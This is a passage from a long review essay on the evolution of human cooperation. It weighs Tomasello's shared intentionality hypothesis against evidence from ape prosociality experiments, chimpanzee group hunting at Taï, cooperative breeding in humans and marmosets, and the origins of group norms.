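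Bonobos are just as inconsistent. In *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, bonobos opened a door for a stranger and ate with it, although they could have kept all the food. But in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, bonobos did not deliver food to members of their own group even when they had little to lose. That study suggests age as one explanation, since its subjects were adults. It also suggests that the small rewards in an experiment may make bonobos more competitive, whereas sharing in the wild usually means the owner tolerates others taking pieces of food too big to finish.

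An ape can therefore tolerate a companion at a meal without choosing to feed it. According to Tomasello and colleagues, chimpanzees help others reach food in some situations, but only when the helpers can't get it themselves. The door experiment met this condition, and the condition may explain why chimpanzees seem kind in some laboratories and indifferent in others.

### After working together

Tomasello's theory depends most on how partners share food they got together. In 2006, Melis, Hare and Tomasello tested whether pairs of chimpanzees would pull a rope together when the food was either in two piles, one in front of each animal, or in a single pile in the middle. Warneken and colleagues gave three-year-olds the same task in 2011. In another 2011 study, Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello compared how children and chimpanzees divided rewards after working together, working side by side, or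 doing no work. The table gives the results as Tomasello and colleagues report them.

| | Chimpanzees | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| **Food in two piles** | Often worked together successfully | Worked together readily |
| **Food in one pile** | The dominant animal often took it all, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials | Worked together readily |
| **Dividing rewards after collaboration, compared with other situations** | No difference; they rarely let the partner take any | Shared more equally after collaboration |

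Chimpanzees could evidently do the pulling, so the prospect of getting nothing stopped them when the food was in a single pile. When Melis and colleagues paired chimpanzees that were especially tolerant of each other around food, the pairs were much more likely to cooperate and to share at the end.

Species differ in tolerance as well. In 2007 Brian Hare and colleagues found that bonobos cooperated more than chimpanzees when food was in one place, but not when it was spread out. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* replicated both findings with 53 pairs of chimpanzees and nine pairs of bonobos. Only four chimpanzee pairs and two bonobo pairs shared food from the single pile, too few to show a difference in sharing between the species. Bonobos cooperated more even though most of their pairs did not share. They were also less aggressive during the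 task, so tolerance may have kept them working together mainly by making it less unpleasant to miss out on the food.

Tolerance doesn't explain why children shared more equally after collaborating, because a tolerant child should be just as willing to share a reward that didn't come from collaboration. The three-year-olds seem to have treated the reward as belonging to both partners because both had worked for it, as Tomasello would expect if they had a joint goal. Adults may have taught them this, since many parents tell children that those who help should get a share. Comparing them with chimpanzees that rarely shared in any situation is also hard, because a small effect of collaboration would have been difficult to detect. In the study by Greenberg and colleagues, though, chimpanzees helped often enough for such an effect to show, and collaboration still made no difference.

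In a 2007 experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, chimpanzees seemed to take no account of what their partners needed or expected, though some researchers have argued that chimpanzees have a sense of fair division. The experiment used a version of the ultimatum game, the best-known test of this sense. One player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about the size of the reward should accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair, and proposers usually offer more to avoid this.

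In 2013 Darby Proctor, Frans de Waal and colleagues reported the opposite. Their chimpanzees proposed a division by choosing one of two tokens, and they chose the equal division more often when they needed the partner's cooperation to get the food. Jensen and colleagues replied that the partners had accepted unequal offers too. This is a serious objection, because a proposer whose offers are always accepted has no reason to make them fairer. It doesn't explain why the proposers' choices changed, but the partners gave no sign of minding unfairness. The weaker chimpanzees in the rope task in effect refused when they stopped pulling, but they had often been left with nothing, so self-interest is enough to explain why they stopped.

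### Motive, tolerance or task?

Nobody has measured all these forms of generosity in the same individuals, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference between the species comes from motive, tolerance or the task. Infants and chimpanzees seem to differ little in their motive to help with an action. Chimpanzees hand over objects and open doors without a reward, and they fall behind infants mainly when the problem is harder to recognise or nobody prompts them. Tolerance explains much of why chimpanzees stop cooperating over a single pile of food, since tolerant pairs do better and cooperation largely recovers when the food comes in two piles. The task matters most in tests of giving food to a companion, where both chimpanzees and bonobos have been generous in some experiments and indifferent in others.

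The best evidence that children and apes differ in motive is that children inform others when they gain nothing from it, and that they share more equally with someone they have worked with. Only the sharing is direct evidence of the motive that Tomasello's account of joint goals requires, because a child who points something out to a stranger may simply be kind. That evidence comes mostly from children of about three, who are old enough to have learned rules about sharing. Testing younger children, and children whose parents don't teach them to divide things equally, would help to show whether children need those rules to treat a reward as "ours".

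## Do chimpanzee hunts and natural ape interactions show shared goals?

The strongest evidence against Tomasello's claim that only humans share goals comes from wild chimpanzees, which hunt monkeys in groups. Christophe Boesch has studied chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire since 1979. He complained in a commentary that *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) called shared goals uniquely human but cited only one source of field data on animals.

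### Drivers, blockers and ambushers

The usual prey at Taï is the red colobus, a monkey that lives in trees 40 to 50 metres high. Chimpanzees weigh four or five times as much as an adult colobus, so the monkey can sit on branches too thin to hold them. The treetops also touch, which gives it many ways to escape. Boesch (2002) describes four hunting roles in *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees*. A driver follows the monkeys and keeps them moving in one direction, without trying to catch one. Blockers climb trees to close off escape routes. A chaser runs after a monkey and tries to catch it. An ambusher hides in a tree that the monkeys haven't reached yet.

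Boesch calls a hunt collaborative when the hunters take different roles that complement each other. By that standard, 211 of 274 group hunts at Taï (77 percent) were collaborative, compared with 6 of 31 at Gombe and none of 37 at Mahale, both in Tanzania. He attributes the difference mainly to the forest. The trees at Gombe are only about 15 metres high, and a chimpanzee hunting alone there succeeds about half the time, so it has little need of partners.

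Ambushing is the hardest role, because the hunter has to predict where the monkeys will go and climb the right tree before they arrive. Males begin to hunt at about ten, but only those over 30 ambushed routinely. Occasionally a hunter seemed to anticipate how another chimpanzee would change the monkeys' route. Boesch counted eight such cases, five of them by a male called Brutus. Every male took all four roles at some point. Boesch compares them to a football team, in which defenders rarely score but play the part the team needs. He acknowledges a possible difference, since nobody has seen chimpanzees plan a hunt beforehand.

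The data already include some of this interpretation, because to tell a driver from a chaser, an observer on the ground has to guess from his movements whether he is trying to catch the monkey. Albiach-Serrano (2024), in *Hunting roles in chimpanzees?*, points out that several chimpanzees could look like a team even if each were independently pursuing the same monkey while avoiding obstacles and one another.

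Tomasello and colleagues interpret the hunts in much this way. One chimpanzee chases a monkey to catch it for itself, or because it has learned that others will join in and it will probably get some meat. Each of the others then goes where it has the best chance of catching the monkey, given where the rest are. They pay close attention to each other, but only to improve their own chances. The monkey ends up surrounded, although no chimpanzee was trying to surround it.

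### Who gets the meat?

Boesch's main argument against this explanation concerns the drivers, who made only 1 percent of the captures he reports in his 2005 commentary. Ambushers made 11 percent, and chimpanzees following the hunt from the ground made 81 percent. A selfish chimpanzee should therefore wait on the ground or learn to ambush, and group hunts should be rare. But the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year.

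The table shows how long chimpanzees ate after a successful hunt, which Boesch used as a measure of how much meat they got.

| Part played in the hunt | Average time spent eating |
|---|---|
| **Caught the monkey** | 58.6 minutes |
| **Ambushed it, allowing for another hunter's effect** | 54.3 minutes |
| **Ambushed it from a tree climbed in advance** | 44.8 minutes |
| **Ambushed it after waiting at the foot of the tree** | 27.3 minutes |
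| **Drove or chased it** | 24.2 minutes |
| **Did not hunt** | 27.8 minutes |

Boesch concludes that the chimpanzees notice what each hunter contributes and reward the most useful roles, which discourages cheating. But if skilled ambushers eat almost as much as the animal that made the catch, self-interest is enough to explain why they ambush. The argument for a joint goal then depends on the drivers and chasers, who ate no longer than chimpanzees that did nothing.

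Tomasello and colleagues answer that a chimpanzee may prefer to start the hunt itself if the alternative is no hunt at all. If the hunt is equally likely to succeed whoever starts it, Boesch's figures imply that a chimpanzee that drives can expect about 24 minutes of eating, while one that waits can expect about 28, but only if another starts. Driving is therefore the better choice unless the chance that another chimpanzee will start is above 87 percent. If the effort of driving offsets the value of five minutes of eating, that threshold falls to 69 percent. Young males also do a lot of the driving, and it may be their best option because they can't yet ambush well.

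Tomasello and colleagues also doubt that chimpanzees reward hunters for their work. At Taï, 83 percent of bystanders get at least some meat, and latecomers get less than bystanders, so the amount an animal gets may depend on how close it is when the monkey is caught. Boesch had already replied that the captor's call attracts most of the chimpanzees within earshot, and that they eat very little until the excitement dies down.

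Later data from two other Taï groups support Boesch on this point. *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni, Preis and colleagues, 2018) reports on 143 hunts. Excluding the animals that made the catch, 97 percent of hunters who begged for meat got some, compared with 70 percent of the other beggars. The hunters did not beg for longer or harass the meat's owner more often, and rank made no difference. They weren't always closer to the owner either. Whenever there were bystanders and more than two hunters, at least one bystander reached the owner before all the hunters did.

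An experiment with captive chimpanzees had the opposite result. In *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, John, Duguid and colleagues (2019) tested groups of three, in which either two animals worked together to get food or one got it alone. The animals that didn't end up holding the food got more of it if they were close by when another took possession, and having helped made no difference. Helpers did beg more, as if they expected a larger share. So chimpanzees may reward hunters at Taï but not everywhere.

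Even at Taï, however, chimpanzees can reward hunters without sharing a goal with them. If the owner of a carcass favours those who hunted, every chimpanzee has a selfish reason to hunt. Stronger evidence that hunting benefits the hunter therefore reduces the need for a joint goal to explain why chimpanzees hunt.

### The males that hunt first

Ian Gilby's by-product mutualism requires even less of the hunters. Its evidence comes mainly from Kanyawara in Uganda and from Gombe. *When cooperation begets cooperation* (McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues, 2015) reports that chimpanzees at Kanyawara hunt the monkeys they meet less than 5 percent of the time when two males are present, but about 40 percent of the time when there are ten. If every male had the same small chance of starting a hunt and ignored the others, ten males would hunt at most 23 percent of the time. A large party must therefore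 make hunting more likely in some other way.

*Economic Profitability of Social Predation Among Wild Chimpanzees* (Gilby, Eberly and Wrangham, 2008) traced much of the effect to two males at Kanyawara. Hunts rarely happened without them, and the study found no evidence of collaboration. *Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities* (Gilby, Machanda and colleagues, 2015) analysed a combined 70 years of data from three communities and identified five "impact hunters". Their presence made group hunts more likely, and they went first more often than chance would predict. Hunting declined after one of them died and another no longer hunted often.

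Going first is risky because male colobus monkeys gang up on the first chimpanzee to climb. While the monkeys are busy with him, the other chimpanzees can climb more safely and are more likely to make a catch. ASU Now's *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015) calls this an "every chimpanzee for himself" strategy.

These studies show that group hunts can happen without a shared goal, but they don't rule one out, because a team with a shared goal would also hunt less if it lost its most eager member. They also don't contradict Boesch's account of Taï, since he too found little collaboration at Gombe. By-product mutualism could explain hunting in some communities but not others.

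Calls might provide better evidence, since partners with a joint goal have a reason to tell each other when to start. Tomasello and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had reported a call or gesture specific to hunting. But *Hunting of mammals by central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* describes hunts in Gabon in which one chimpanzee often gave a short, loud call just before the chase, and some chimpanzees waiting on the ground then ran to join in. The caller may simply have been excited. Even a deliberate signal to start would not show a shared goal, because fish do something similar. *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* reports that groupers in the Red Sea signal to moray eels to get them to hunt.

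### What would settle the question?

Boesch, Tomasello and Gilby can all explain why hunters end up on different sides of a monkey. Researchers could test whether hunters respond to each other as well as to the monkey by looking for cases in which one hunter moves and another changes position before the monkey moves. Brutus's ambushes may be examples. They count against the simplest version of by-product mutualism but not against Tomasello's view, since he accepts that hunters watch each other.

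Boesch and Tomasello make different predictions only when the best position for the group is not the best for the individual. Suppose an ambusher has a 20 percent chance of catching the monkey, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will. If he leaves his tree to close a gap, his own chance falls to 5 percent, but the chance that someone else catches it rises to 65 percent. If the captor eats for 59 minutes and a hunter who doesn't make the catch eats for 24, the ambusher can expect about 17 minutes of eating if he stays and 19 if he closes the gap, so even a selfish hunter would go. If hunters who don't make the catch ate for only 10 minutes, he could expect about 14 minutes if he stayed and 9 if he went, so a selfish hunter would stay.

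A chimpanzee that regularly closed gaps in the second case would be giving up meat so that the hunt could succeed, as Boesch's account predicts but Tomasello's does not. Because captors at Taï share so much meat, though, self-interest and a joint goal will often lead to the same move there. Researchers would also have to follow every hunter at once and estimate each one's chances. Samuni and colleagues did not study how hunters coordinated their movements, and they couldn't track every adult in nine of the 80 successful hunts.

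Persistence is easier to observe. The chimpanzees searched for monkeys together, moving slowly and quietly, before about half of the hunts. When the first hunt failed, they tried again on 19 of the 22 days when they had searched, compared with 10 percent of days when they hadn't. This resembles commitment to a common purpose, but chimpanzees that set out because each wanted meat would also keep trying. Better evidence of a shared goal would be a hunter that already had meat and still helped the others get theirs, or hunters that treated one who gave up halfway worse than one who never joined.

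Kaufmann credits the wild chimpanzees that hunt at Taï with interlocking plans. In her example, a chimpanzee anticipates before the hunt begins that it will drive the prey towards another member of the group. But she accepts that the extent to which hunts depend on such intentions is very controversial. A selfish driver could also expect the prey to go there, so her interpretation also needs evidence that the driver wants the two of them to succeed together.

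### Starting and ending a game

Apes also groom and play together, which brings them no food. The question is whether they treat these activities as something they have agreed to do. In his Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on shared intentionality, Tomasello names Raphaela Heesen and Marlen Fröhlich's work as a guide to the research that disputes his view.

People usually begin and end a joint activity with a word or a look. In 2021 Heesen, Klaus Zuberbühler and colleagues looked for the same behavior in 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive chimpanzees and bonobos. Bonobos exchanged signals and looked at each other before playing 90 percent of the time, and chimpanzees did so 69 percent of the time. They did something similar at the end of 92 percent of bonobo interactions and 86 percent of chimpanzee ones. Socially close bonobos spent less time on this, just as people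 tend to be less formal with friends. The researchers argue that joint commitment is partly a process of starting and stopping together, and that the common ancestor of humans and apes already had it.

The study shows that apes coordinate the beginning and end of an activity, but they may do so for reasons other than commitment. A chimpanzee that is about to wrestle needs to show that it isn't attacking. Friends can predict each other better, so they need fewer signals whether or not they feel committed. An ape may also look at its partner before leaving to check the partner's mood. A test of commitment in Gilbert's and Tomasello's sense would need to show whether the partner objects when an ape leaves without a signal, and whether it objects less when the ape signals first. The interrupted tug-of-war with apes came closer to testing this but did not settle it.

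Wild bonobos also cooperate with members of other groups, which weakens the contrast between humans and other apes described at the start. In 2023 Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported that members of two neighbouring groups at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, groomed each other, shared food and formed coalitions. Bonobos that were cooperative within their own group were more likely to have such ties, especially with cooperative members of the other group. So not all great apes are hostile to outsiders. But one animal can groom or feed another without a joint goal, so this is better evidence of tolerance and partner choice than of shared intentionality.

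### Are the laboratory comparisons fair?

If wild apes show more cooperation than captive ones, the experiments may be part of the reason. Boesch (2012) argues that comparisons with captive apes ignore the role of experience in social skills. A captive chimpanzee may have only a few sessions with an unfamiliar apparatus, whereas a Taï male in Boesch's data needs about 20 years of practice to become a reliable ambusher. Albiach-Serrano reports that chimpanzees have consistently failed to cooperate spontaneously in such tests, but that some learned to cooperate after enough experience or training.

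Laboratory experiments can also make apes look more capable than they are. Albiach-Serrano reviews experiments that seem to show chimpanzees choosing good partners and understanding a partner's role, and she suspects that the set-up explains some of these results. Captivity is therefore a reason to be less certain about what apes' successes and failures in experiments show.

Children also usually have a partner of their own species, while many apes are tested with a human. Toddlers benefit further from having an adult partner, since they do much worse with each other. In another commentary on the 2005 article, Celia Brownell, Sara Nichols and Margarita Svetlova write that one-year-olds who know each other exchange looks or sounds less than once an hour, and two-year-olds about once every five minutes. In their research, they found little sign of collaboration between children until the end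 of the second year or well into the third. Some of the skill that 18-month-olds show with an adult may therefore come from the adult.

This objection doesn't apply to every experiment. When researchers paired three-year-olds with each other and chimpanzees with each other, the children still shared more equally after working together and the chimpanzees did not. The objection is stronger against the 2006 study in which toddlers tried to bring an adult back, because all the apes in that study had a human partner.

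That study also included only three chimpanzees. Even if half of all young chimpanzees would try to bring a partner back, there would be a one-in-eight chance that a random sample of three included none of them.

Researchers also usually decide which apes will work together. In 2016 Malini Suchak, Frans de Waal and colleagues instead gave a pulling task to a whole group of 11 adult chimpanzees. Two or three had to pull at once to get food, and others could push them aside or steal it. The chimpanzees competed a lot at first, but eventually cooperated 3,565 times, at least five times as often as they competed. Victims protested against thieves or stopped working near them, and dominant animals sometimes stepped in.

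This is strong evidence against the view that chimpanzees have almost no way of dealing with free riders. It is weaker evidence that they punish cheats on someone else's behalf. A dominant animal may step in only to stop a conflict from getting worse, as Tomasello and colleagues say of interventions in fights, and an ape may avoid a thief to protect its own food. The study shows that chimpanzees can keep cooperating when they choose their own partners and have time to learn, but it doesn't show whether they think of the work as shared.

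### If apes share goals, why don't they have human culture?

In his encyclopedia entry, Tomasello replies more generally to researchers who credit great apes with joint commitments, joint attention, conventions, norms and cooperative communication. If apes really do all this, he writes, it is unclear why they have not created artifacts and practices like those of human cultures.

The reply works only if shared intentionality is enough to produce such a culture, but in Tomasello's own theory, joint intentionality alone doesn't produce it. The human ancestors in the first step of his theory had joint goals without modern human culture, so apes could also have joint goals without it. Apes' lack of human-like culture is better evidence that they lack collective intentionality or have only a limited form of it.

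Other differences could also explain the absence. In another commentary on the 2005 article, the linguist Derek Bickerton argues that language may have come first. In his view, the simplest utterances would have needed no more shared intentionality than living apes have, and language and shared intentionality could then have strengthened each other. Tomasello and colleagues had argued the reverse, that language depends on the ability to share intentions. If Bickerton is right, apes could form simple joint goals and still lack culture because they never began to develop language.

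Anyone who thinks apes have all these abilities to the same degree as humans must still answer Tomasello's question by finding something else that explains why human culture is so different. The question is much less of a problem for those who think apes form joint goals rarely, or only with familiar partners. In 2005 Tomasello and colleagues described shared intentionality as a small difference with large effects. A difference in how often apes want to share a goal, or in how long they keep to it, could be such a difference even if Boesch is right about the hunts at Taï.

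## Did shared child care come before shared foraging?

The difference between humans and other apes, however large, arose in only one ape lineage. Hawkes doubts that foraging explains why, and prefers the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's hypothesis that the pressure to share attention and feelings first acted on babies who needed care.

An ape mother normally rears one infant at a time, without help. A human mother often has her next baby years before the last one can feed itself, and she can do this only because other people help. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera estimate that fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of child care after early infancy, averaged across many present-day cultures. Biologists call this way of raising young cooperative breeding.

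Hrdy argues that shared child care changed what infants had to do to survive. A chimpanzee infant has its mother's full attention, but a human infant competes for it with siblings, and helpers can choose which child to carry or feed. Infants who were better at reading adults' moods and winning their interest would have got more care. Primates are most likely to die in infancy, so even a small advantage could have mattered.

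In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, Hrdy and Burkart (2020) think this was happening by 2 million years ago, in the early human species *Homo erectus*. In their account, an infant whose babbling brings food learns to babble more, and over generations the infants who learn such things best leave more descendants.

Fieldwork shows how human and chimpanzee infancy differ. Among Ju/'hoan hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, Melvin Konner saw people pass infants around the fire, each person smiling and talking to the baby face to face. At Gombe, Frans Plooij found that chimpanzee mothers spent most of their time alone with their infants. When a mother stopped letting her infant take her food, the infant kept grabbing at it without looking up at her face.

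### Where the helpers came from

Hawkes and her colleagues explain the help with the grandmother hypothesis, which they developed after seeing how much food older Hadza women in East Africa gather. As the climate became drier, the foods that young children could collect for themselves grew scarce, so mothers had to feed them for longer after weaning. A female whose fertility was ending could feed her grandchildren, so her daughter could have another baby sooner.

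Hamilton's rule shows why grandmothers could evolve to help their daughters raise children. A grandmother and her daughter have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favors helping if the grandmother gives up less than half a child of her own for each extra child her daughter raises. Near the end of her fertility, she gives up almost nothing. Females who lived longer could help more grandchildren, so longer lives would have become more common.

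In 2012 Peter Kim and colleagues tested this with a computer simulation. They started with a population that lived and bred like apes, and added help from grandmothers. At first, grandmothers made up less than 1 percent of the carers, but lifespans still lengthened into the human range.

The simulation supports only part of Hrdy's argument, because the simulated children did not differ in their ability to attract care. Hawkes points out that there were never enough grandmothers for all the children who could have used one, so a more engaging child would have had an advantage. But the simulated grandmothers took only children aged two or over, and real infants begin to share attention at about nine months. To explain this early start, Hrdy has to rely on competition for care from the mother and from helpers who take younger babies.

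### Years before a child can forage

The best evidence for the hypothesis is how early children want to share things with others. Infants smile and coo at people in their first months. At around nine months they begin to show and offer objects, and soon they point at things just to share their interest. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera note that infants do much of this more readily with adults than with other infants, as one would expect if the behavior evolved to win care.

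Researchers in Kyoto found that during the first two months, chimpanzee mothers and infants looked into each other's eyes much as humans do. But the infants never went on to show or give objects to anyone.

Hawkes also reports findings that don't fit her view so well. Newborn humans and chimpanzees differed on only one of 25 scores in a standard assessment, the one for muscle tone. At 12 months, chimpanzees' attachments to their carers looked surprisingly like those of human infants. Kim Bard reports that chimpanzees raised with warm relationships and manufactured things to play with often attend to objects together with others. So some of the difference may come from how people and apes raise their young.

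David Leavens and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the timing. Chimpanzee infants can soon move about and get what they want, but human babies can't, so they have to get someone to fetch it. This explains well why babies point to ask for things, but not why a baby points at a dog across the street and is satisfied when an adult looks at it and smiles.

### What marmosets add

Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik, anthropologists in Zurich, looked for evidence in other species. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys from Central and South America, are the only primates besides humans in which helpers provide much of the food for the young. Mothers usually have twins and become pregnant again almost at once, and the rest of the group helps carry and feed the young.

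*Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive marmosets may share up to 80 percent of the food they obtain in sharing tests. They often hold food out and call the young to take it, whereas ape mothers mostly tolerate their young taking some. Infant marmosets also babble at length, and adults are more likely to approach them when they do.

A comparison of 15 primate species found that the amount of care from individuals other than the mother best predicted how readily animals gave food to their group. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* calls this the most convincing evidence for a link between cooperative breeding and generosity, but cautions that the comparison included only primates and that all its cooperative breeders apart from humans belonged to the marmoset and tamarin family. Those species may have inherited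 their generosity from one common ancestor, which would make them closer to one independent example than to several.

Results from individual species are mixed. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists azure-winged magpies among the animals that have shown generosity in tests. Meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, which also breed cooperatively, did not. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) studied 49 marmosets and found that groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant. This counts against a simple rule that more helpers make a group more generous, although she had expected sex to matter because males do more of the caring.

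Tomasello and colleagues accept that shared child care may have made our ancestors kinder and more tolerant, but they object that it can't explain joint goals, because helpers who carry infants, keep watch or bring food rarely have to act at the same moment. Partners in a joint hunt have to form a joint goal, divide the roles and tell each other what they need to know, all at the same time.

Hrdy and Burkart mention some closer coordination, such as marmosets cracking open tough fruit together. But they accept that a marmoset will follow another's gaze without registering what the other sees, and that marmosets don't help more when others are watching. The evidence from marmosets therefore supports the claim that shared child care favours generosity, but not the claim that it produces shared intentionality.

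Hrdy and Burkart reply that human ancestors started with much larger brains than marmosets and already understood something about what others want, so the same pressure on infants could have had a greater effect. They point out that captive chimpanzees raised by both their mothers and responsive human carers are more eager to help than wild ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it means studying marmosets can't test the most important part of the hypothesis.

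### Large brains and slow childhoods

In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) give another argument that shared child care came early. Primates with larger brains grow up more slowly and have fewer young. The researchers cite an estimate that a primate species with a brain larger than about 665 cubic centimetres would have too few births to survive if mothers reared their young alone. Female brains average 326 cubic centimetres in bonobos, 434 in gorillas and 1,213 in humans. Our ancestors must therefore have had help before their brains passed the limit. *Homo erectus* had probably passed it already, since brains had roughly doubled from about 400 cubic centimetres by then.

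This puts shared child care before very large brains, but not necessarily before shared foraging. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which came first, and they say early humans were already scavenging and hunting together about 2 million years ago.

They still think child care is the simpler starting point. In other primates, a general willingness to share food evolves readily alongside help with infants, and cooperation between adults seems to involve some of the same hormones as infant care. Both reasons help explain why adults would share a carcass, but they don't explain how adults would plan to get one.

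### The combined model

Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera try to explain both the early start and the later skills. In their model, shared child care and shared foraging evolved together and reinforced each other. A mother with helpers could forage more productively, and the helpers got a share of what she brought back. Shared intentionality was useful for different reasons at each stage of life.

| Age | Whom the individual has to win over | What shared intentionality is useful for |
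|---|---|---|
| **0–3 years** | Mothers and other carers | Getting food, care and attention |
| **4–12 years** | Adults, and children of about the same age | Helping adults, and making plans, dividing things and keeping commitments with equals |
| **13 years and over** | Foraging partners and possible mates | Getting food together |

The process started with emotion. Infants who shared smiles and laughter with adults got more care. At around nine months, this wish to share combined with the ability, which all great apes have, to understand that others have goals and can see things. Besides sharing feelings, infants then began to share attention to objects.

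These skills could then have "migrated up" as individuals kept them beyond infancy and found them useful with other children, and later with foraging partners. Skills useful to adults could also "migrate down", because individuals who developed them earlier had more time to practise. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera compare this to running, which might have evolved for chasing prey and then appeared earlier in life because it helped children escape predators.

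The model explains why babies are so sociable without assuming that they need all the abilities hunters need. But selection can act at any age and shift abilities earlier or later in development, so almost any age of onset would fit the model. Its only definite prediction is that, at the start of this evolution, infants shared attention before adults did.

### Planer's reversed order

Planer (2023), a philosopher, challenges that claim in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*. He reads the model as a sequence of evolutionary steps, though he allows that its proposers may have meant something more modest.

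Planer argues that a wish to share feelings, added to an ape's understanding of goals, isn't enough for shared attention. To share attention with an adult, an infant also needs some grasp of what the adult thinks about the infant's thoughts. He finds little or no evidence that other apes have this ability, so the model has to explain where it came from.

He illustrates the ability with an experiment by Gerlind Grosse and colleagues, in which 18-month-olds asked an adult for a toy. When she handed over the right toy but talked as if they had wanted a different one, the children often repeated or corrected their request, even though they had what they wanted. They did not do so when she understood the request but refused it. They apparently cared what she thought they wanted.

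Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera could answer that competition for care favoured this ability too. An infant who could tell whether an adult had noticed its signal would know when to try again, even if the adult had no such insight into the infant.

Planer's other objection is harder to answer. The infant's strategy works only if adults become fonder of a baby who shares attention with them. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera cite evidence that adults today feel closer to someone after attending to the same thing together. But in their model, adults would have needed this tendency before they could share attention themselves. Planer thinks the tendency makes much more sense if it evolved once people were already collaborating a lot, because people who attend to the same things can predict each other better.

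Hawkes offers a partial defence by noting that many primates are strongly attracted to infants. A smile might therefore have worked on adults from the start, but it is less clear why showing them a stone would have. Chimpanzees show little interest in sharing mental states and don't use shared attention to build alliances, so Planer infers that they don't bond in this way. He accepts that the objection loses most of its force if apes turn out to do so.

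His alternative puts shared foraging first. Adults who foraged together learned to coordinate better, without any new genes. As they came to depend on foraging together, selection favoured individuals who understood how others saw them and who bonded over shared attention. Infants benefited from developing these abilities early only after that, because adults were then ready to respond. Shared child care made shared intentionality appear at a younger age but did not create it.

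Planer also asks why infants would share attention to win care, since developing the necessary parts of the brain early takes energy and babies can attract adults in other ways. They can look cute, smell pleasant or be plump, and human newborns are about 10 to 14 percent fat, compared with 3 to 4 percent for chimpanzees. Planer answers that sharing attention, unlike plumpness, also helps infants learn from adults. This would also explain why infants prefer to share attention with adults, so that preference doesn't specifically support Hrdy's hypothesis.

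Planer's order also has a difficulty, because it requires demanding forms of shared foraging to be very old. If early humans mostly scavenged in noisy groups, as Sterelny suggests, they had little need to know what their partners thought of them. Planned hunting may have come more than a million years after mothers began to rely on helpers, and on Planer's account, infants would have competed for care all that time without sharing attention.

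### Which observations would help?

Shared child care best explains why babies try so hard to engage adults, and why this happens in humans but not in apes whose mothers rear them alone. Shared foraging better explains why older children keep track of roles, hold partners to agreements and share more equally after working together, since a baby needs none of this to win care. The fact that babies start engaging adults so early counts against the original foraging hypothesis, but Planer's version also explains it, so it doesn't favor either his view or Hrdy's.

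Fossils could help show which came first. Teeth give some evidence of when infants stopped nursing, and Burkart and colleagues cite signs of earlier weaning in australopithecines, which lived before *Homo erectus*. If mothers had regular help long before hunting required planning, Hrdy's order would become more likely. Firm evidence that planned hunting came before early weaning would favour Planer's. Neither finding would show directly what infants or hunters were thinking.

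Researchers could test this more directly by comparing living species on whether they share attention and goals, not only on how generous they are. The chimpanzees at Taï are an important case because mothers there rear infants without regular helpers, but adults hunt in groups. If Boesch is right that these hunters share a goal, joint goals can evolve without shared child care.

Hrdy's view could gain support if young apes with several carers began to show things to others just to share their interest. Chimpanzees raised by people already do some of this, but people may have taught them to. Studying apes with several ape carers would be a better test, although great ape mothers are very reluctant to let others hold their newborns.

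## How did cooperation between partners become group norms?

Whether shared intentionality began with child care or with foraging, it explains how people cooperate with partners they know, but not yet why they queue behind strangers or why someone at the back objects when a person pushes in at the front. Tomasello and colleagues explain such behaviour with the second step of their hypothesis, in which members of a whole cultural group came to think of themselves as a "we".

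In their account, foraging with a few partners worked well until groups grew and began to compete with each other. They link this change to the appearance of modern humans, when small bands joined into tribes. People had to work with near-strangers, and needed to know whether these strangers had the right skills and would do their part. Cheating also became easier, because each person's help mattered less in a large group and it was harder to find out how everyone had behaved.

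### From a habit to an institution

Suppose two people collect wild honey together. One smokes out the bees, and the other climbs the tree and cuts the comb. After a few trips, it becomes their habit for the climber to wait until the smoke has reached the nest.

In a tribe of several hundred, a climber may have to work with a smoker she has never met. The two can start at once if everyone in the tribe does the job the same way and this is common ground among them, which makes the habit a convention. Chimpanzees also learn techniques from each other and keep them up over generations, but Tomasello and colleagues think they don't understand a technique as something the group has in effect agreed on and could have done differently.

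People also use conventions to tell who belongs to their group. Someone who smokes out bees, cooks and talks as we do probably grew up among us and knows our other customs. People therefore have a reason to do things the usual way even when another way works just as well.

Judgements of partners change in a similar way. If a smoker is careless, the climber can complain or find somebody else. Once the whole tribe knows what a smoker has to do for everyone to get honey, a person who complains speaks for the group: "That's not how you smoke out bees." This standard is a social norm, and it applies to anyone who takes the role, including the person complaining. A smoker who ignores it risks losing the honey and also seems not to care what the group thinks.

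Finally, a role can become part of an institution. Suppose the tribe agrees that one woman will divide the honey. She may take honeycomb from other people's baskets, which would be theft if anyone else did it. She has this right only because everyone recognises it. Searle calls this kind of position a status function, and Tomasello and colleagues see an early form of it in pretend play, when children agree that a stick is a bird.

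This account explains why many norms favour cooperation, since they grew out of complaints about bad partners. It is less helpful for a norm about what to wear to a wedding, which doesn't make anyone a better partner. Tomasello explains such norms mostly as ways to show group membership.

### Who stops the thief?

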